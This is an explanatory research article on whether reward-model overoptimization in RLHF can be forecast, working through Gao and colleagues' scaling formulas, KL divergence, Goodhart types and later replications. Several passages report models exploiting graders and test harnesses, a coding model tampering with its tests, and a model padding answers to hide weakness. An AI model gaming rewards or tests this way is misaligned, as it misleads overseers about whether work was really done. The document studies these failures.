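# Can reward-model overoptimization be forecast? Scaling curves and ensemble disagreement as early warnings

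## What an overoptimization curve is, and what a forecast would have to do

Reward model overoptimization is a failure in which developers train a language model to score well on a learned measure of quality, and past some point the score keeps rising while the quality stalls or falls. The measure is a reward model, a neural network trained on people's choices between pairs of answers to score new answers in their place. Developers use it because training needs far more judgments than people could supply. Training a language model this way is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and developers have used it for summarizing, question answering and general chat assistants.

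Overoptimization is hard to see from inside a training run. In *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation*, a lecture from his course on RLHF, Lambert describes a recurring pattern in which the training reward keeps climbing while separate evaluations of the model peak and then decline. Held-out prompts, the usual safeguard against overfitting, do not catch this, because the model earns a higher reward on new prompts too. The best available measurement is human judgment, which is expensive. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) needed thousands of labeler hours to collect the training comparisons for essentially one task, summarizing Reddit posts. A preference rate based on 2,500 comparisons still has a standard error of about one percentage point, and tracing a decline takes many such rates, one for each stage of the run.

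So developers often have to decide whether to continue training before the measurement exists. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that endorsed almost anything users told it, and withdrew the update three days later. According to Lambert, the training run had looked healthy on the company's metrics, and no deployment test tracked flattery. A forecast of the turning point would let developers stop in time without first taking the measurements that reveal it.

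### From comparisons to a score

A person reads two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one. The reward model gives each answer a number, r, and the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired contests, turns the difference between two numbers into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring response's chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Elo ratings use the same formula, as the online explainer *From Bradley-Terry to InfoNCE* points out. Training adjusts the network to assign high probability to the choices people made. Stiennon and colleagues used the negative logarithm of that probability as the loss for each pair.

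Only differences between scores matter in this procedure, so the zero point is arbitrary and researchers set it by convention, for instance by making the starting model's average score zero. The network also learns from a narrow sample of answers written by existing models and people, so its training data provide no guidance on how to score kinds of answer missing from that sample.

### Two ways to optimize against the score

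The simpler method is best-of-n sampling: draw n answers from the model and keep the one that the reward model scores highest. The model itself does not change, only the choice among its outputs. Reinforcement learning does change the model. An algorithm (usually proximal policy optimization, PPO) generates answers, scores them, and shifts the model's weights toward answers that scored well, over many steps. Stiennon and colleagues did not feed the raw score into PPO. Their reward for an answer y to a prompt x was

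R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

where π is the model in training, π₀ is the model at the start and β is a constant. The second term charges the model for answers that it now produces much more readily than it did at the start. It keeps the outputs varied, and it also keeps them close to the kind of text that the reward model saw in its own training.

The average of that logarithm over the new model's answers is the KL divergence, the standard measure of how far optimization has moved a model. Its unit is the nat because the logarithm is natural. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* gives the example of a procedure that keeps the first sample to fall in some subset of the possible answers. The KL divergence is then the negative logarithm of that subset's probability, so a subset with a probability of one in a thousand gives 6.9 nats.

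For best-of-n there is a formula, and it follows from ranks. Give every possible answer its percentile u by reward, so that a single random draw has u spread evenly between 0 and 1. The best of n draws then has density n·u^(n−1), and its KL divergence from the even spread is the average of log(n·u^(n−1)), which is log n + (n−1) times the average of log u. For the winning draw that last average is −1/n, so

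KL = log n − (n−1)/n

With n = 4 this gives 0.64 nats. With n = 1,000 it gives 6.91 − 1.00, about 5.9 nats, and with n = 60,000 it gives 11.00 − 1.00, about 10 nats. Sixty times as many draws add only four nats, so reaching large KL values with best-of-n soon takes a very large number of draws. Researchers often plot against d, the square root of the KL divergence, which is 2.4 and 3.2 for the two larger values.

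Stiennon and colleagues gave the formula in a footnote, and later work commonly treated it as exact. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that it is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely answers, one better than the other. However large n becomes, best-of-n can at most make the model always give the better answer, which is a move of log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit. The formula is accurate when the n draws are unlikely to contain the same answer twice. Their guarantee requires n² times the probability of the most likely answer to be far below 1, so at n = 60,000 every answer's probability must be far below one in 3.6 billion. Paragraph-long answers probably meet that condition, but one-word answers do not. A forecast that uses the formula for its horizontal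 axis may therefore overstate how far the model has moved.

Reinforcement learning has no such formula, so researchers estimate the divergence from samples. The same divergence also has different effects under the two methods. Stiennon and colleagues found that at equal average reward, labelers judged best-of-n and PPO summaries similar in quality, but the PPO model had diverged further from its starting point. A safe distance measured under best-of-n therefore does not apply to reinforcement learning.

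### The curve

An overoptimization curve plots two scores against the amount of optimization. The proxy reward is the score from the reward model being optimized against, and the gold reward is the score from whatever standard the experimenter treats as the truth. As optimization increases, the proxy reward keeps rising, while the gold reward rises more slowly, peaks and then falls. Overoptimization is the stretch after the gold reward peaks.

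Stiennon and colleagues drew an early version of this curve using human judgments as the standard. They trained a range of models against an initial version of their reward model, with different values of β, and had labelers compare the results with human-written reference summaries. Light optimization improved the summaries, but further optimization made them worse, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with the labelers' preferences. The researchers remarked, in an early statement of the forecasting problem, that nobody knew how much one could optimize against a reward model before its evaluations became useless.

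Most later work replaces the labelers with a model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a large reward model as the gold standard and had it label the comparisons that trained smaller proxy models, so gold scores took only computing time. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste and colleagues, 2023) explains that real human preferences are too complex for a network of finite capacity to capture, and that making the gold model much larger than the proxy imitates this shortfall.

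The gold reward also comes from a model, though, so it can be wrong, and the curve averages over many prompts. Gao and colleagues give an example that shows both points, the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With n = 10 sampled answers, the one with the highest proxy reward was "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. At n = 100 it was an answer about a tornado (−0.34), and at n = 30,000 one about potholes (0.55). The gold score fell and then recovered, so this prompt does not follow the average curve. The gold model also scored the pothole answer above the correct answer, a sponge.

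### Why the gold reward falls

This problem is an example of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, which says that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms, which Garrabrant first set out in the post *Goodhart Taxonomy*. Answer length can illustrate all four, and reward models do overvalue it. When labelers improved a summary by shortening it, the larger reward model of Stiennon and colleagues scored the improved version higher 62.6% of the time, while people preferred it 76.4% of the time.

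Regressional Goodhart occurs when selecting on a proxy selects for error along with quality. Longer answers are better on average, but the correlation is loose, so the longest of a hundred answers is long partly because of padding and is less good than its length suggests. In extremal Goodhart, optimization moves outside the range in which the proxy tracked the goal. Longer answers may always have been better in the training comparisons, but stop being better at several pages. Causal Goodhart arises when proxy and goal share a cause. Informative answers tend to be long, but training a model to write longer answers does not make it more informative. Adversarial Goodhart requires an agent with its own aims. A model trying to get a weak answer accepted could hide the weakness in extra text if it had detected that graders prefer longer answers.

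These mechanisms have different consequences for the shape of the curve. Gao and colleagues worked out the regressional case for a proxy that equals the gold reward plus independent error, both with normal distributions. Each unit of proxy reward then brings an expected gold reward of

Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(error))

When the gold reward and the proxy's error have equal variances, half of every proxy gain is real. The fraction is always positive, so regressional Goodhart of this sort flattens the gold curve but never turns it downward. Gao and colleagues attribute the actual fall mainly to extremal Goodhart. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) makes a related distinction between a weak form of the law, where further optimization is useless, and a strong form, where it does harm. A forecast has to predict whether gold reward will level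 off or fall, because a developer can tolerate a plateau.

Extremal Goodhart is also the hard type to predict. Garrabrant's post gives an example in which a proxy and a goal are positively correlated under a normal distribution that is cut off at a circle. If we draw k points and keep the one with the highest proxy value, both values improve at first as k grows. With enough draws, the selected point approaches the place on the circle where the proxy is highest, and there the goal is back at its average. At small k, the selected points follow the correlation and give almost no hint of the boundary. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes extremal Goodhart as harder to anticipate than regressional Goodhart for much the same reason, which is that behavior changes sharply as the system scales up.

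Manheim and Garrabrant divide the extremal type into two variants. In one, the proxy is a simplified version of the true relation, and the terms it leaves out gradually matter more as optimization proceeds. In the other, the relation itself changes at some threshold, as when wind exceeds the speed that an instrument can register. Early measurements could in principle detect the growing error in the first variant, but measurements below the threshold may show no sign of the second.

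The post *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that the taxonomy's adversarial category is too broad to be of much use, and that regressional Goodhart does not seem to be what the original law was about. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) describes the taxonomy as a helpful set of case distinctions but not a full formalization. It is useful as a vocabulary, but it can't be used to compute the peak of an overoptimization curve.

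Gao and colleagues did not expect adversarial effects in their experiments because their models were too weak to produce them, but they warned that their fitted trends might break down once models became strong enough. Lambert reports that models in large-scale reinforcement learning now exploit graders, test harnesses and tools instead of solving the task. This exploitation need not involve an agent with aims of its own, but it means the 2022 trends need retesting before anyone relies on them.

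### What a forecast could predict, and how to grade it

Four quantities are worth forecasting. Developers could use the location of the peak, measured in KL divergence or training steps, to decide when to stop. They could use its height to decide whether a reward model is worth optimizing against, or whether to train a larger one or collect more comparisons first. The gap between proxy and gold reward would show how far to discount a finished run's proxy score. The onset of reward hacking is the training step at which a stated share of outputs earns high reward by exploiting a flaw in the reward signal. Onset is more useful for failures that appear as a distinct trick, such as a coding model tampering with its tests, than for slow drift.

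These targets require different levels of accuracy. Near a smooth peak the gold curve is almost flat, so a small error in the forecast location loses little quality, but near a sudden collapse the same error can lose a lot.

Claims to have predicted overoptimization also differ in how much they predict. Four grades separate them:

- A fit is a formula that describes a curve after someone has measured it. It needs gold scores along the whole curve, the decline included, so by itself it forecasts nothing.
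- An extrapolation predicts later points on a curve from its earlier points. Gao and colleagues chose their formula for best-of-n from data up to n = 1,000 and only then sampled up to n = 60,000, which they could fairly call "a true advance prediction". An extrapolation still needs gold scores for the early part of the run, and it counts for most when those early points stop short of the peak. A formula that has already seen the curve turn has only to continue the fall.
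- A transfer predicts the curve of a new reward model or training run from measurements on other ones. Gao and colleagues could predict peak gold scores for reward models of different sizes, because the constants in their formulas changed smoothly with size. The gold scores come from earlier runs, and the danger is that the new run differs from them in some way that they never varied.
- A label-free warning is a signal of coming failure that needs no gold reward to compute. One candidate is ensemble disagreement, the spread of scores that several separately trained reward models give the same answer.

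When no gold scores exist from the current run or earlier ones, only a label-free warning can work. Someone must have checked the signal against gold reward elsewhere, the signal must move before gold reward peaks, and it must not give a warning in runs that are going well. KL divergence fails the last condition. In the reinforcement learning runs of Gao and colleagues, it rose steadily both before and after the peak, so a developer can use it to decide when to stop only if earlier runs have shown what value to stop at.

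## The 2022 experiment that fitted the curves

Developers who want to stop a run at a chosen KL divergence need a value from earlier runs. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI measured many runs to find out whether such values follow a pattern that would carry over to new runs. They found one short formula for the gold reward under best-of-n sampling and another for reinforcement learning. Some of their results are strict forecasts. Others are fits, including some that look like forecasts.

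### The set-up

The experiment copied the training of InstructGPT, a version of the GPT-3 language model that OpenAI tuned to follow written instructions. The prompts were instructions for many kinds of task, and every network came from the GPT-3 family. The language model being optimized, usually called the policy, had 1.2 billion parameters in most runs and 6 billion in a few. Before optimizing a policy, Gao and colleagues trained it for two passes on answers written by people. Each reward model had an extra output that produced a single number.

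InstructGPT's reward model, with 6 billion parameters, served as the gold model in place of human raters. A policy wrote two answers to the same prompt, the gold model scored both, and the researchers marked the higher-scoring answer as preferred. They made 100,000 comparisons this way, held back 10% for testing, and trained proxy reward models on the other 90,000. The proxies had 3 million to 3 billion parameters. The researchers also trained two smaller proxies but left them out because they did little better than chance and did not follow the trend. The smooth trends therefore describe reward models that had learned something from their data.

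The researchers set the starting policy's average gold score to zero and scaled the gold scores to a variance of one, so a gold reward of 0.5 is a gain of half a standard deviation. They also rescaled the proxies, because the training labels always marked the higher-scoring answer as preferred. Such labels omit how close the two scores were, so a reward model trained on them has the wrong degree of confidence.

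Measuring best-of-n at very large n would cost far too much if researchers drew n fresh answers for each trial. OpenAI had described a cheaper method in its post on measuring Goodhart's law. Draw N answers once and rank them by proxy reward. The answer in place i, counting from the bottom, is the best of a random group of n if the other n − 1 members all come from the i − 1 answers below it, which happens with probability

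C(i−1, n−1) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. With N = 4 and n = 2 the four probabilities are 0, 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. Averaging the gold scores with these weights gives the expected result for every n up to N from the same batch of answers. When n equals N, all the weight falls on the single top answer for each prompt, so the estimate is noisiest at the far end of the curve.

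The researchers used PPO for reinforcement learning, mostly with default settings and with no KL penalty in all but one experiment. They caution that other settings might give different trends.

### The two formulas

With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold reward R under best-of-n sampling is

R(d) = d (α − β d)

and under reinforcement learning it is

R(d) = d (α − β log d)

α and β are constants that the researchers fit separately for each method. In both formulas α measures how much gold reward each unit of d brings early on, and β measures how fast that return shrinks. Under best-of-n the loss grows in proportion to d. Under reinforcement learning it grows only with the logarithm of d, so the curve bends over and falls more slowly.

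The formulas use d, the square root of KL divergence, because KL divergence grows with the square of a small change. For example, moving the mean of a standard normal distribution by δ gives a KL divergence of δ²/2 nats, so d is proportional to how far the distribution has moved. Leo Gao posted a summary of the paper on the Alignment Forum, an online forum for AI safety research, where a reader objected that KL divergence behaves like a distance only for small changes. Gao and colleagues replied that earlier work had used it, that it puts a hard limit on how much the policy's output probabilities can change, and that the method doesn't require a true distance. Another reader asked about using entropy, a measure of how varied the outputs are, as the horizontal axis. The reply was that entropy moves around more than KL during training, so the curve would probably look similar but noisier, and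 the formula would fit it less well.

The researchers chose both formulas by testing different forms against data, though they suspected that there were deeper theoretical reasons for them. The reinforcement-learning formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, and they acknowledge that it probably does not hold near that point. They tried replacing log d with log(1 + d), which makes the slope finite, but the new formula extrapolated substantially worse. They also tried a power law, d(α − β d^γ), which adds a third constant. It fit best at small values of γ, where it is nearly the same as the logarithmic formula.

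The peaks follow from setting the slope to zero. For best-of-n the slope is α − 2βd, so

peak at d = α / 2β, with gold reward α² / 4β

For reinforcement learning the slope is α − β − β log d, so

peak at d = exp(α/β − 1), with gold reward β d

Gao and colleagues caption a graph of maximum best-of-n scores for different reward models by giving the maximum as α/2β. But α/2β is the value of d at which the score peaks, so it has the wrong units for a score. The conference version of the paper repeats the mistake. Anyone using numbers from the graph should first work out whether it plots the peak's location or its height.

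The formulas also give the point where continued optimization would wipe out the whole gain. Best-of-n returns to the starting policy's gold reward at d = α/β, with twice the d and four times the KL divergence at the peak. Reinforcement learning returns to it at d = exp(α/β), with about 2.7 times the d and 7.4 times the KL divergence at the peak.

### What the researchers forecast and what they fitted

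The best-of-n formula passed the stronger test, predicting results in advance from n = 1,000 to n = 60,000, or from about 6 nats to about 10. Gao and colleagues went that far because OpenAI had reported earlier in 2022 that in settings such as summarization, reinforcement learning typically reached about 10 nats before the true objective started to fall. On the d scale, the test extended about 30% past the data the researchers had when they chose the formula.

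The strength of this test depends on where each curve peaks. By the formula, the peak lies beyond n = 1,000 only if α/β is above about 4.9. For a reward model with a lower ratio, the gold reward was already falling in the data the researchers started from, so they were forecasting how the fall would continue. Gao and colleagues plot α and β but do not list their values, so a reader has to estimate the ratio from the graphs.

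The test for reinforcement learning was weaker. Gao and colleagues fitted α and β to the early part of each run and compared the resulting curve with the later part. In the conference version, they add that they had chosen the form of the equation after seeing all the data. They rejected log(1 + d) partly because it extrapolated badly, so the later points had already influenced their choice of formula. The test shows that constants fitted to the early part of a run predict the rest well once the right formula is known, but not that anyone could have found that formula from the early part.

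The constants behind the predicted peaks come from runs with reward models of the same sizes, so the predictions don't count as transfers to reward models that nobody had optimized against. Gao and colleagues report no test in which they left out one size, fitted the trend to the others and predicted the missing peak.

The 2022 experiment did not produce a satisfactory formula for the proxy reward. The proxy reward grows roughly in proportion to d at large distances, but the best-of-n curve bends slightly, so a straight line fits it poorly, and extrapolations were systematically too low for both methods. Developers don't need this formula during a run, because they can measure the proxy reward directly, but they would need it to forecast the gap between the proxy and gold rewards before a run.

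The formulas do not describe single prompts. The gold scores for the riddle about the thing full of holes fell and then recovered, and no choice of α and β can reproduce this because both formulas give a single peak. A developer who knows where the average gold score peaks therefore does not know which prompts are already past their own peaks.

### How the constants change with size and data

Gao and colleagues varied the size of the reward model while keeping the policy at 1.2 billion parameters and the data at 90,000 comparisons. Under best-of-n, α and β both changed approximately logarithmically with size, so each doubling of the reward model changed each by a roughly constant amount. Under reinforcement learning, one value of α fit every size, and only β changed. Under both methods, β fell as reward models grew. With α fixed, a lower β moves the reinforcement-learning peak further out,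 so larger reward models can withstand more optimization.

This is the most useful pattern in the paper for forecasting, since under reinforcement learning it reduces the problem to predicting one constant, which follows a trend. But the trend can't continue indefinitely, because a β that falls by the same amount with every doubling of reward model size reaches zero at some finite size, where the formula has no peak. The trend therefore supports reasonable forecasts for reward models somewhat larger than the measured ones, but not for much larger ones.

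According to *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, developers cannot always use a larger reward model, because they usually build reward models from language models that already required extensive training. A forum reader asked whether ten reward models of 10 million parameters each would do better than one of 100 million. Gao and colleagues had run few experiments of this kind, but they guessed that the ten would do a lot worse if each simply trained on a different split or ordering of the data.

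To test the effect of data size, the researchers held the reward model at 12 million parameters and varied the number of comparisons. More data gave higher gold rewards and less overoptimization, but α and β changed less regularly than they did with reward-model size. A theoretical rule for the effect of data would therefore be useful, and later researchers have proposed one. Below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Larger models needed almost as many comparisons to get past this threshold, which contradicted some of OpenAI's other internal findings, so the result may be specific to this set-up.

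The researchers checked whether the small data sets had given the reward models too few training steps. They measured validation loss, the average loss on held-back comparisons, which is 0.693 for a model that guesses at random. The loss was 0.686 after one pass over 2,000 comparisons and 0.684 after four passes. One pass over 8,000 different comparisons took as many steps as the four passes and gave a loss of 0.655. The gold reward after optimization did not change with the extra passes but improved substantially with the new comparisons.

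Gao and colleagues hypothesized that two reward models with the same validation loss would hold up equally well under optimization, whatever their mix of size and data. If so, developers could estimate the height of the peak before optimizing anything, because they can compute validation loss from held-back comparisons. The researchers compared validation loss with the gold reward at n = 1,000 and described the result as weak evidence for the hypothesis. The comparison covers only one amount of best-of-n optimization, which is too little to show that the whole curve depends on validation loss alone.

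Policy size mattered less than the researchers expected. The 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold reward than the 1.2-billion one and gained less from optimization, but gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was almost the same. Repeating the comparison with a 3-billion-parameter reward model gave similar results. If this holds more widely, developers could find the peak with a small policy and apply the same KL value to a large one. They could not reuse the number of training steps, because the larger policy had a lower KL divergence after the same number of steps. Two policy sizes are not enough to establish a trend, and the researchers describe this part of their work as brief.

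KL values are not comparable between optimization methods. Under reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, the divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, and the policy has to diverge much further than under best-of-n to get the same change in reward. The two methods looked much more alike when gold reward was plotted against proxy reward, although reinforcement learning started with a larger gap between the two rewards and later reached a higher peak in gold reward.

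Because of this quadratic growth, d increases roughly in proportion to the number of steps, so a developer can use the early part of a run to convert a forecast peak into a stopping time. If a policy reaches d = 1 after 100 steps, a peak forecast at d = 7.4 should come at around step 740.

### How accurate the constants have to be

A developer can estimate the constants by dividing the formulas by d. Under reinforcement learning, R/d equals α − β log d, so a plot of R/d against log d is a straight line with slope −β. Two gold measurements determine the line, and further measurements test whether the data follow it.

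An invented run with α = 0.3 and β = 0.1 peaks at d = 7.4, or about 55 nats, with a gold reward of 0.74. A developer who measures the gold reward at 1 nat and 16 nats without error gets 0.30 and 0.65. If the second measurement is 0.03 too high, the forecast peak moves to 77 nats with a gold reward of 0.83. If it is 0.03 too low, the forecast peak moves to 40 nats with a gold reward of 0.67. Since gold scores have a standard deviation of about one, an error of 0.03 is typical for an average over roughly 1,100 answers. Scoring that many answers is expensive when people do it, though trivial when the gold standard is a model.

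The reinforcement-learning peak is at a KL divergence of exp(2(α/β − 1)), so a small error in α/β can move the forecast a long way. With a true ratio of 3, a 10% overestimate moves it from about 55 to about 100 nats. The best-of-n peak is at (α/2β)², so the same overestimate puts that forecast only 21% too far out. For reinforcement learning, the forecast error grows as reward models improve, because the same percentage error in a higher ratio adds more to the exponent. If the peak is at 10 nats, as in OpenAI's earlier experience with reinforcement learning, the ratio is about 2.15 and a 10% overestimate moves the forecast only to about 15 nats.

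A developer who misses the peak loses less gold reward than you might expect from these numbers. If the developer stops at x times the peak d, the formulas give a share x(2 − x) of the peak gold reward for best-of-n and x(1 − log x) for reinforcement learning. The table applies both formulas to a developer who stops at the forecast peak.

| Error in α/β | Best-of-n: forecast peak KL, relative to the true one | Best-of-n: share of peak gold reward | RL with true α/β = 3: forecast peak KL | RL: share of peak gold reward |
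|---|---|---|---|---|
| −20% | 0.64 | 96% | 16 nats | 88% |
| −10% | 0.81 | 99% | 30 nats | 96% |
| none | 1.00 | 100% | 55 nats | 100% |
| +10% | 1.21 | 99% | 99 nats | 94% |
| +20% | 1.44 | 96% | 181 nats | 73% |

With a 10% overestimate, a developer using reinforcement learning would train to almost twice the intended KL divergence and still keep 94% of the achievable gain. Overshooting loses more of the gain than undershooting, which is a reason to stop somewhat before the forecast peak. These estimates assume that the true curve is as smooth as the formula's.

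Forecasts of the peak's height are more sensitive to estimation error. If the true ratio of α to β is 3 and β is known exactly, overestimating α by 10% makes the forecast peak reward 35% too high under reinforcement learning and 21% too high under best-of-n. Someone deciding whether a reward model is worth optimizing against would therefore need better estimates than someone deciding when to stop.

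### What α and β might mean

Gao and colleagues connect α and β to two types of Goodhart's law. Regressional error with normal distributions reduces every gain by a fixed proportion, so they think it appears in α. The proxy reward grows roughly linearly with d, and they measure the regressional effect by how much its slope exceeds α. They expect β to reflect mostly extremal Goodhart. If so, the fall in β with size means that larger reward models are more robust on unfamiliar answers. They expect causal Goodhart to look much like the regressional kind, so these curves could not be used to distinguish the two.

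A forum reader doubted that the types of Goodhart's law separate so neatly into terms of an equation. Gao and colleagues partly agreed: they thought the special case in which the proxy is the gold reward plus independent, well-behaved noise could be separated cleanly, but that the rest was "a bit blurry". The conference version keeps the interpretation of α but drops the discussion of extremal, causal and adversarial Goodhart.

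This account also does not fit well with α staying constant across reward model sizes under reinforcement learning. A larger reward model should contain less noise, so one would expect α to change with size. If it does not, any reduction in regressional Goodhart has to come entirely from a change in the slope of the proxy reward, a quantity the researchers had trouble fitting. A forecaster can use the formulas without this interpretation. The interpretation would matter for predicting which interventions help, but it is a plausible hypothesis with little direct evidence.

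### The KL penalty as early stopping

Most practical training includes a KL penalty, which lowers a policy's reward as it moves away from its starting point. Gao and colleagues varied the penalty's strength, using a policy and a reward model of 1.2 billion parameters each. At a given KL divergence from the starting point, the gold reward was the same whatever the penalty's strength. A stronger penalty made the policy settle at a smaller divergence, so it had the same effect on gold reward as stopping an unpenalized run early.

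This is convenient for forecasting, because one curve would serve for every penalty strength, and the strength would only determine where on the curve a run ends. But at the same KL divergence, penalized runs had higher proxy rewards than unpenalized runs and the same gold rewards, so the gap between the two rewards was larger. A developer who inferred gold reward from proxy reward using a relationship measured without a penalty would overestimate a penalized run's gold reward.

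One forum reader found this result shocking, since it means that the penalty produces a different policy that the gold model happens to score the same. leogao and his co-authors had no firm explanation. They guessed that penalized runs take many more steps to reach the same KL divergence and that something odd happens in the extra steps, perhaps additional exploitation of the reward model that would disappear with a good enough one. Another reader asked whether they had quantified the equivalence with early stopping. They had observed that the curves overlapped but had not measured how far apart an early-stopped policy and a penalized one were.

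They were also less confident in this finding than in the others. It reappeared in other environments, but not under some other training settings. PPO has a built-in penalty on moving too far from a recent version of the policy, which also slows the growth of KL divergence. That penalty seemed to lead to less overoptimization than the explicit one, and the researchers did not know why. Before using a single curve for all penalty strengths, a developer should check that the curves overlap under their own settings.

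### A prediction for repeated rounds of fresh data

Developers often collect new comparisons on the current policy's answers, retrain the reward model and continue. Gao and colleagues used their formula to predict how much this helps. They assumed that α and β stay the same in every round and that distances add up, which follows if d grows in proportion to the number of steps. Suppose that k rounds cover a total distance d. Each round covers d/k and earns

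(d/k) (α − β log(d/k))

Adding up the k rounds gives

d (α − β log d + β log k)

so the gain from working in rounds is β d log k. The gain contains β and not α, so on their reading fresh data reduces extremal Goodhart and leaves the regressional kind untouched. With α/β = 3, going as far as the single-round peak in four rounds would bring 2.4 times the gold reward that one round brings.

The formula becomes implausible when taken further. Each round's reward peaks at the same distance, so stopping every round at its peak gives k times the reward of a single round, with no diminishing returns. The formula also predicts unlimited reward from splitting a fixed distance into ever smaller pieces, because its slope is infinite at d = 0. The researchers recognized that the result can hold only up to some number of rounds, but did not know how many. Their comparison of policy sizes also showed that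 a policy that starts with a higher gold reward gains less from optimization. A successful round raises the starting reward for the next one, so α and β are unlikely to stay the same.

Later evidence supports the direction of the prediction more than its size. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, simulated four rounds with small models and found that overoptimization shrank but did not disappear, and that the gains diminished after the third round for most methods.

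### What the synthetic set-up leaves out

Using a model as the gold standard makes overoptimization look milder than it is. The gold model and the proxies share an architecture and a family of pretrained networks, so they probably make some of the same mistakes, and when both overrate an answer, the experiment doesn't count it as a failure. In the conference version, Gao and colleagues state that their method can give only a lower bound on overoptimization, and that the underestimate probably grows as the proxy approaches the gold model in size. The largest proxy had 3 billion parameters, half as many as the gold model. Some of the improvement at the top of the size range may therefore come from the proxy becoming more similar to the gold model, and a forecast that extends the trend in β to larger reward models would contain the same error.

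In the forum discussion, Gao and colleagues listed three gaps between what developers want and what they train on. The reward model fails on answers unlike its training data, it fits its training data imperfectly, and the data do not fully express what people intend, since raters may prefer answers that only look good. The experiment includes only the first two gaps. Gao and colleagues thought the third plausibly contained most of the difficulty, and a peak measured against a gold model does not reflect it.

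They also worked almost entirely in one environment. They mentioned visually similar results for WebGPT, OpenAI's model that answers questions by browsing the web, and said that confirming the results in other settings was an important next step. Later researchers have repeated the measurements with other training methods, other reward models and human raters.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" advises caution about extrapolating from its results because stronger models may break the trends. The paper calls it plausible that adversarial Goodhart comes with phase changes, which are abrupt shifts in behavior at some level of capability. The warning applies to every forecast made with the formulas.

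## Repeat tests with other training methods, reward models and human raters

Gao and colleagues measured their curves on one family of models, almost entirely in one environment, and used a model as the gold standard. Other experiments found the same rise and fall in quality with human raters, with training methods that have no separate reward model, and with reward models that write out a verdict. The evidence for Gao and colleagues' formula is much weaker. One group fitted it outside the original set-up after measuring the whole curve, and a simpler formula fitted about as well. None of these experiments predicted a peak in quality before reaching it.

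### Human raters

Stiennon and colleagues published their human-rated curve two years before the formula. Its points come from separate PPO runs, and small changes in the KL penalty greatly changed how far the policy moved from the starting model. With penalty coefficients of 0.10, 0.07 and 0.05, three policies trained against the same reward model ended 3.8, 9.4 and 19.0 nats away. The curve extends to a policy at 250 nats.

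Stiennon and colleagues trained their final policies against a later reward model, and the policies ended at 18 nats (1.3 billion parameters) and 14 nats (6.7 billion). In OpenAI's later experience, the true objective starts to fall at about 10 nats in settings like this. Labelers still preferred the smaller policy's summaries to the human-written references 61% of the time. Both results can hold because a policy can be past its peak and still beat the references. To locate the peak, a developer needs ratings at several distances.

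The labelers also rated best-of-n sampling, with n up to 2,048 (about 6.6 nats), for three reward models and for ROUGE, an older automatic measure that counts the words a summary shares with a reference summary. Quality peaked sooner under ROUGE than under any of the reward models, and at a much lower preference rate. These human ratings support the idea that a worse proxy breaks down earlier, a pattern Gao and colleagues later found among reward models of different sizes. But knowing which of two proxies is worse is not enough to predict where quality will peak under either.

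Human judgment is also a noisy gold standard. Labelers agreed with each other on 72% of the training comparisons, and the researchers agreed on 73% of a test set. Agreement fell to about 65% on the hardest comparisons, which were between two varied samples from a single policy trained with reinforcement learning. Stiennon and colleagues gave no formula for their curve, so the curve supports the shape Gao and colleagues reported but doesn't test their equation.

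### Training without a separate reward model

Many developers now skip the reward model and train the policy directly on the comparisons. These methods start from a known result about the reinforcement-learning objective. If the reward is r and the KL penalty has strength λ, the best possible policy is

π(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/λ)

where π₀ is the starting model. Solving for the reward gives r = λ log[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)], plus a term that is the same for every answer to a prompt. The policy therefore defines its own reward, and a developer can put this implicit reward into the Bradley-Terry formula and train the policy as if it were a reward model. Let Δ be the implicit reward of the preferred answer minus that of the rejected one. Direct preference optimization (DPO) minimizes

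log(1 + e^(−Δ))

Two related methods use the same Δ. Identity preference optimization (IPO) minimizes (Δ − 1)², and sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC) minimizes the amount by which Δ falls short of 1.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that overoptimization also occurs with these three methods. It occurs even though none of them samples new answers during training, which means the policy never searches for answers that a reward model overrates. They trained policies of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 comparisons of Reddit summaries, using all three methods and seven penalty strengths. Instead of a gold reward, they used a win rate, the share of prompts on which GPT-4 preferred the policy's summary to the one in the data set.

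Win rates rose and then fell as KL divergence increased. With weak penalties, most of the 6.9-billion-parameter runs did best within the first quarter of one pass through the data, then got worse as the divergence kept growing. Under the same penalties, the 1-billion-parameter policies moved much further from their starting point and declined almost immediately. The largest policy under IPO showed little or no decline. Win rates followed a similar rise and fall with another model, Gemma 2 2B, on a data set about helpfulness and harmlessness.

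The effect of policy size differs from the 2022 result, where policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at nearly the same KL divergence. This is probably because a policy trained with DPO is also its own reward model, so a larger policy gets the benefit that Gao and colleagues found in larger reward models. A developer using DPO therefore can't find a safe KL value with a small policy and apply it to a large one.

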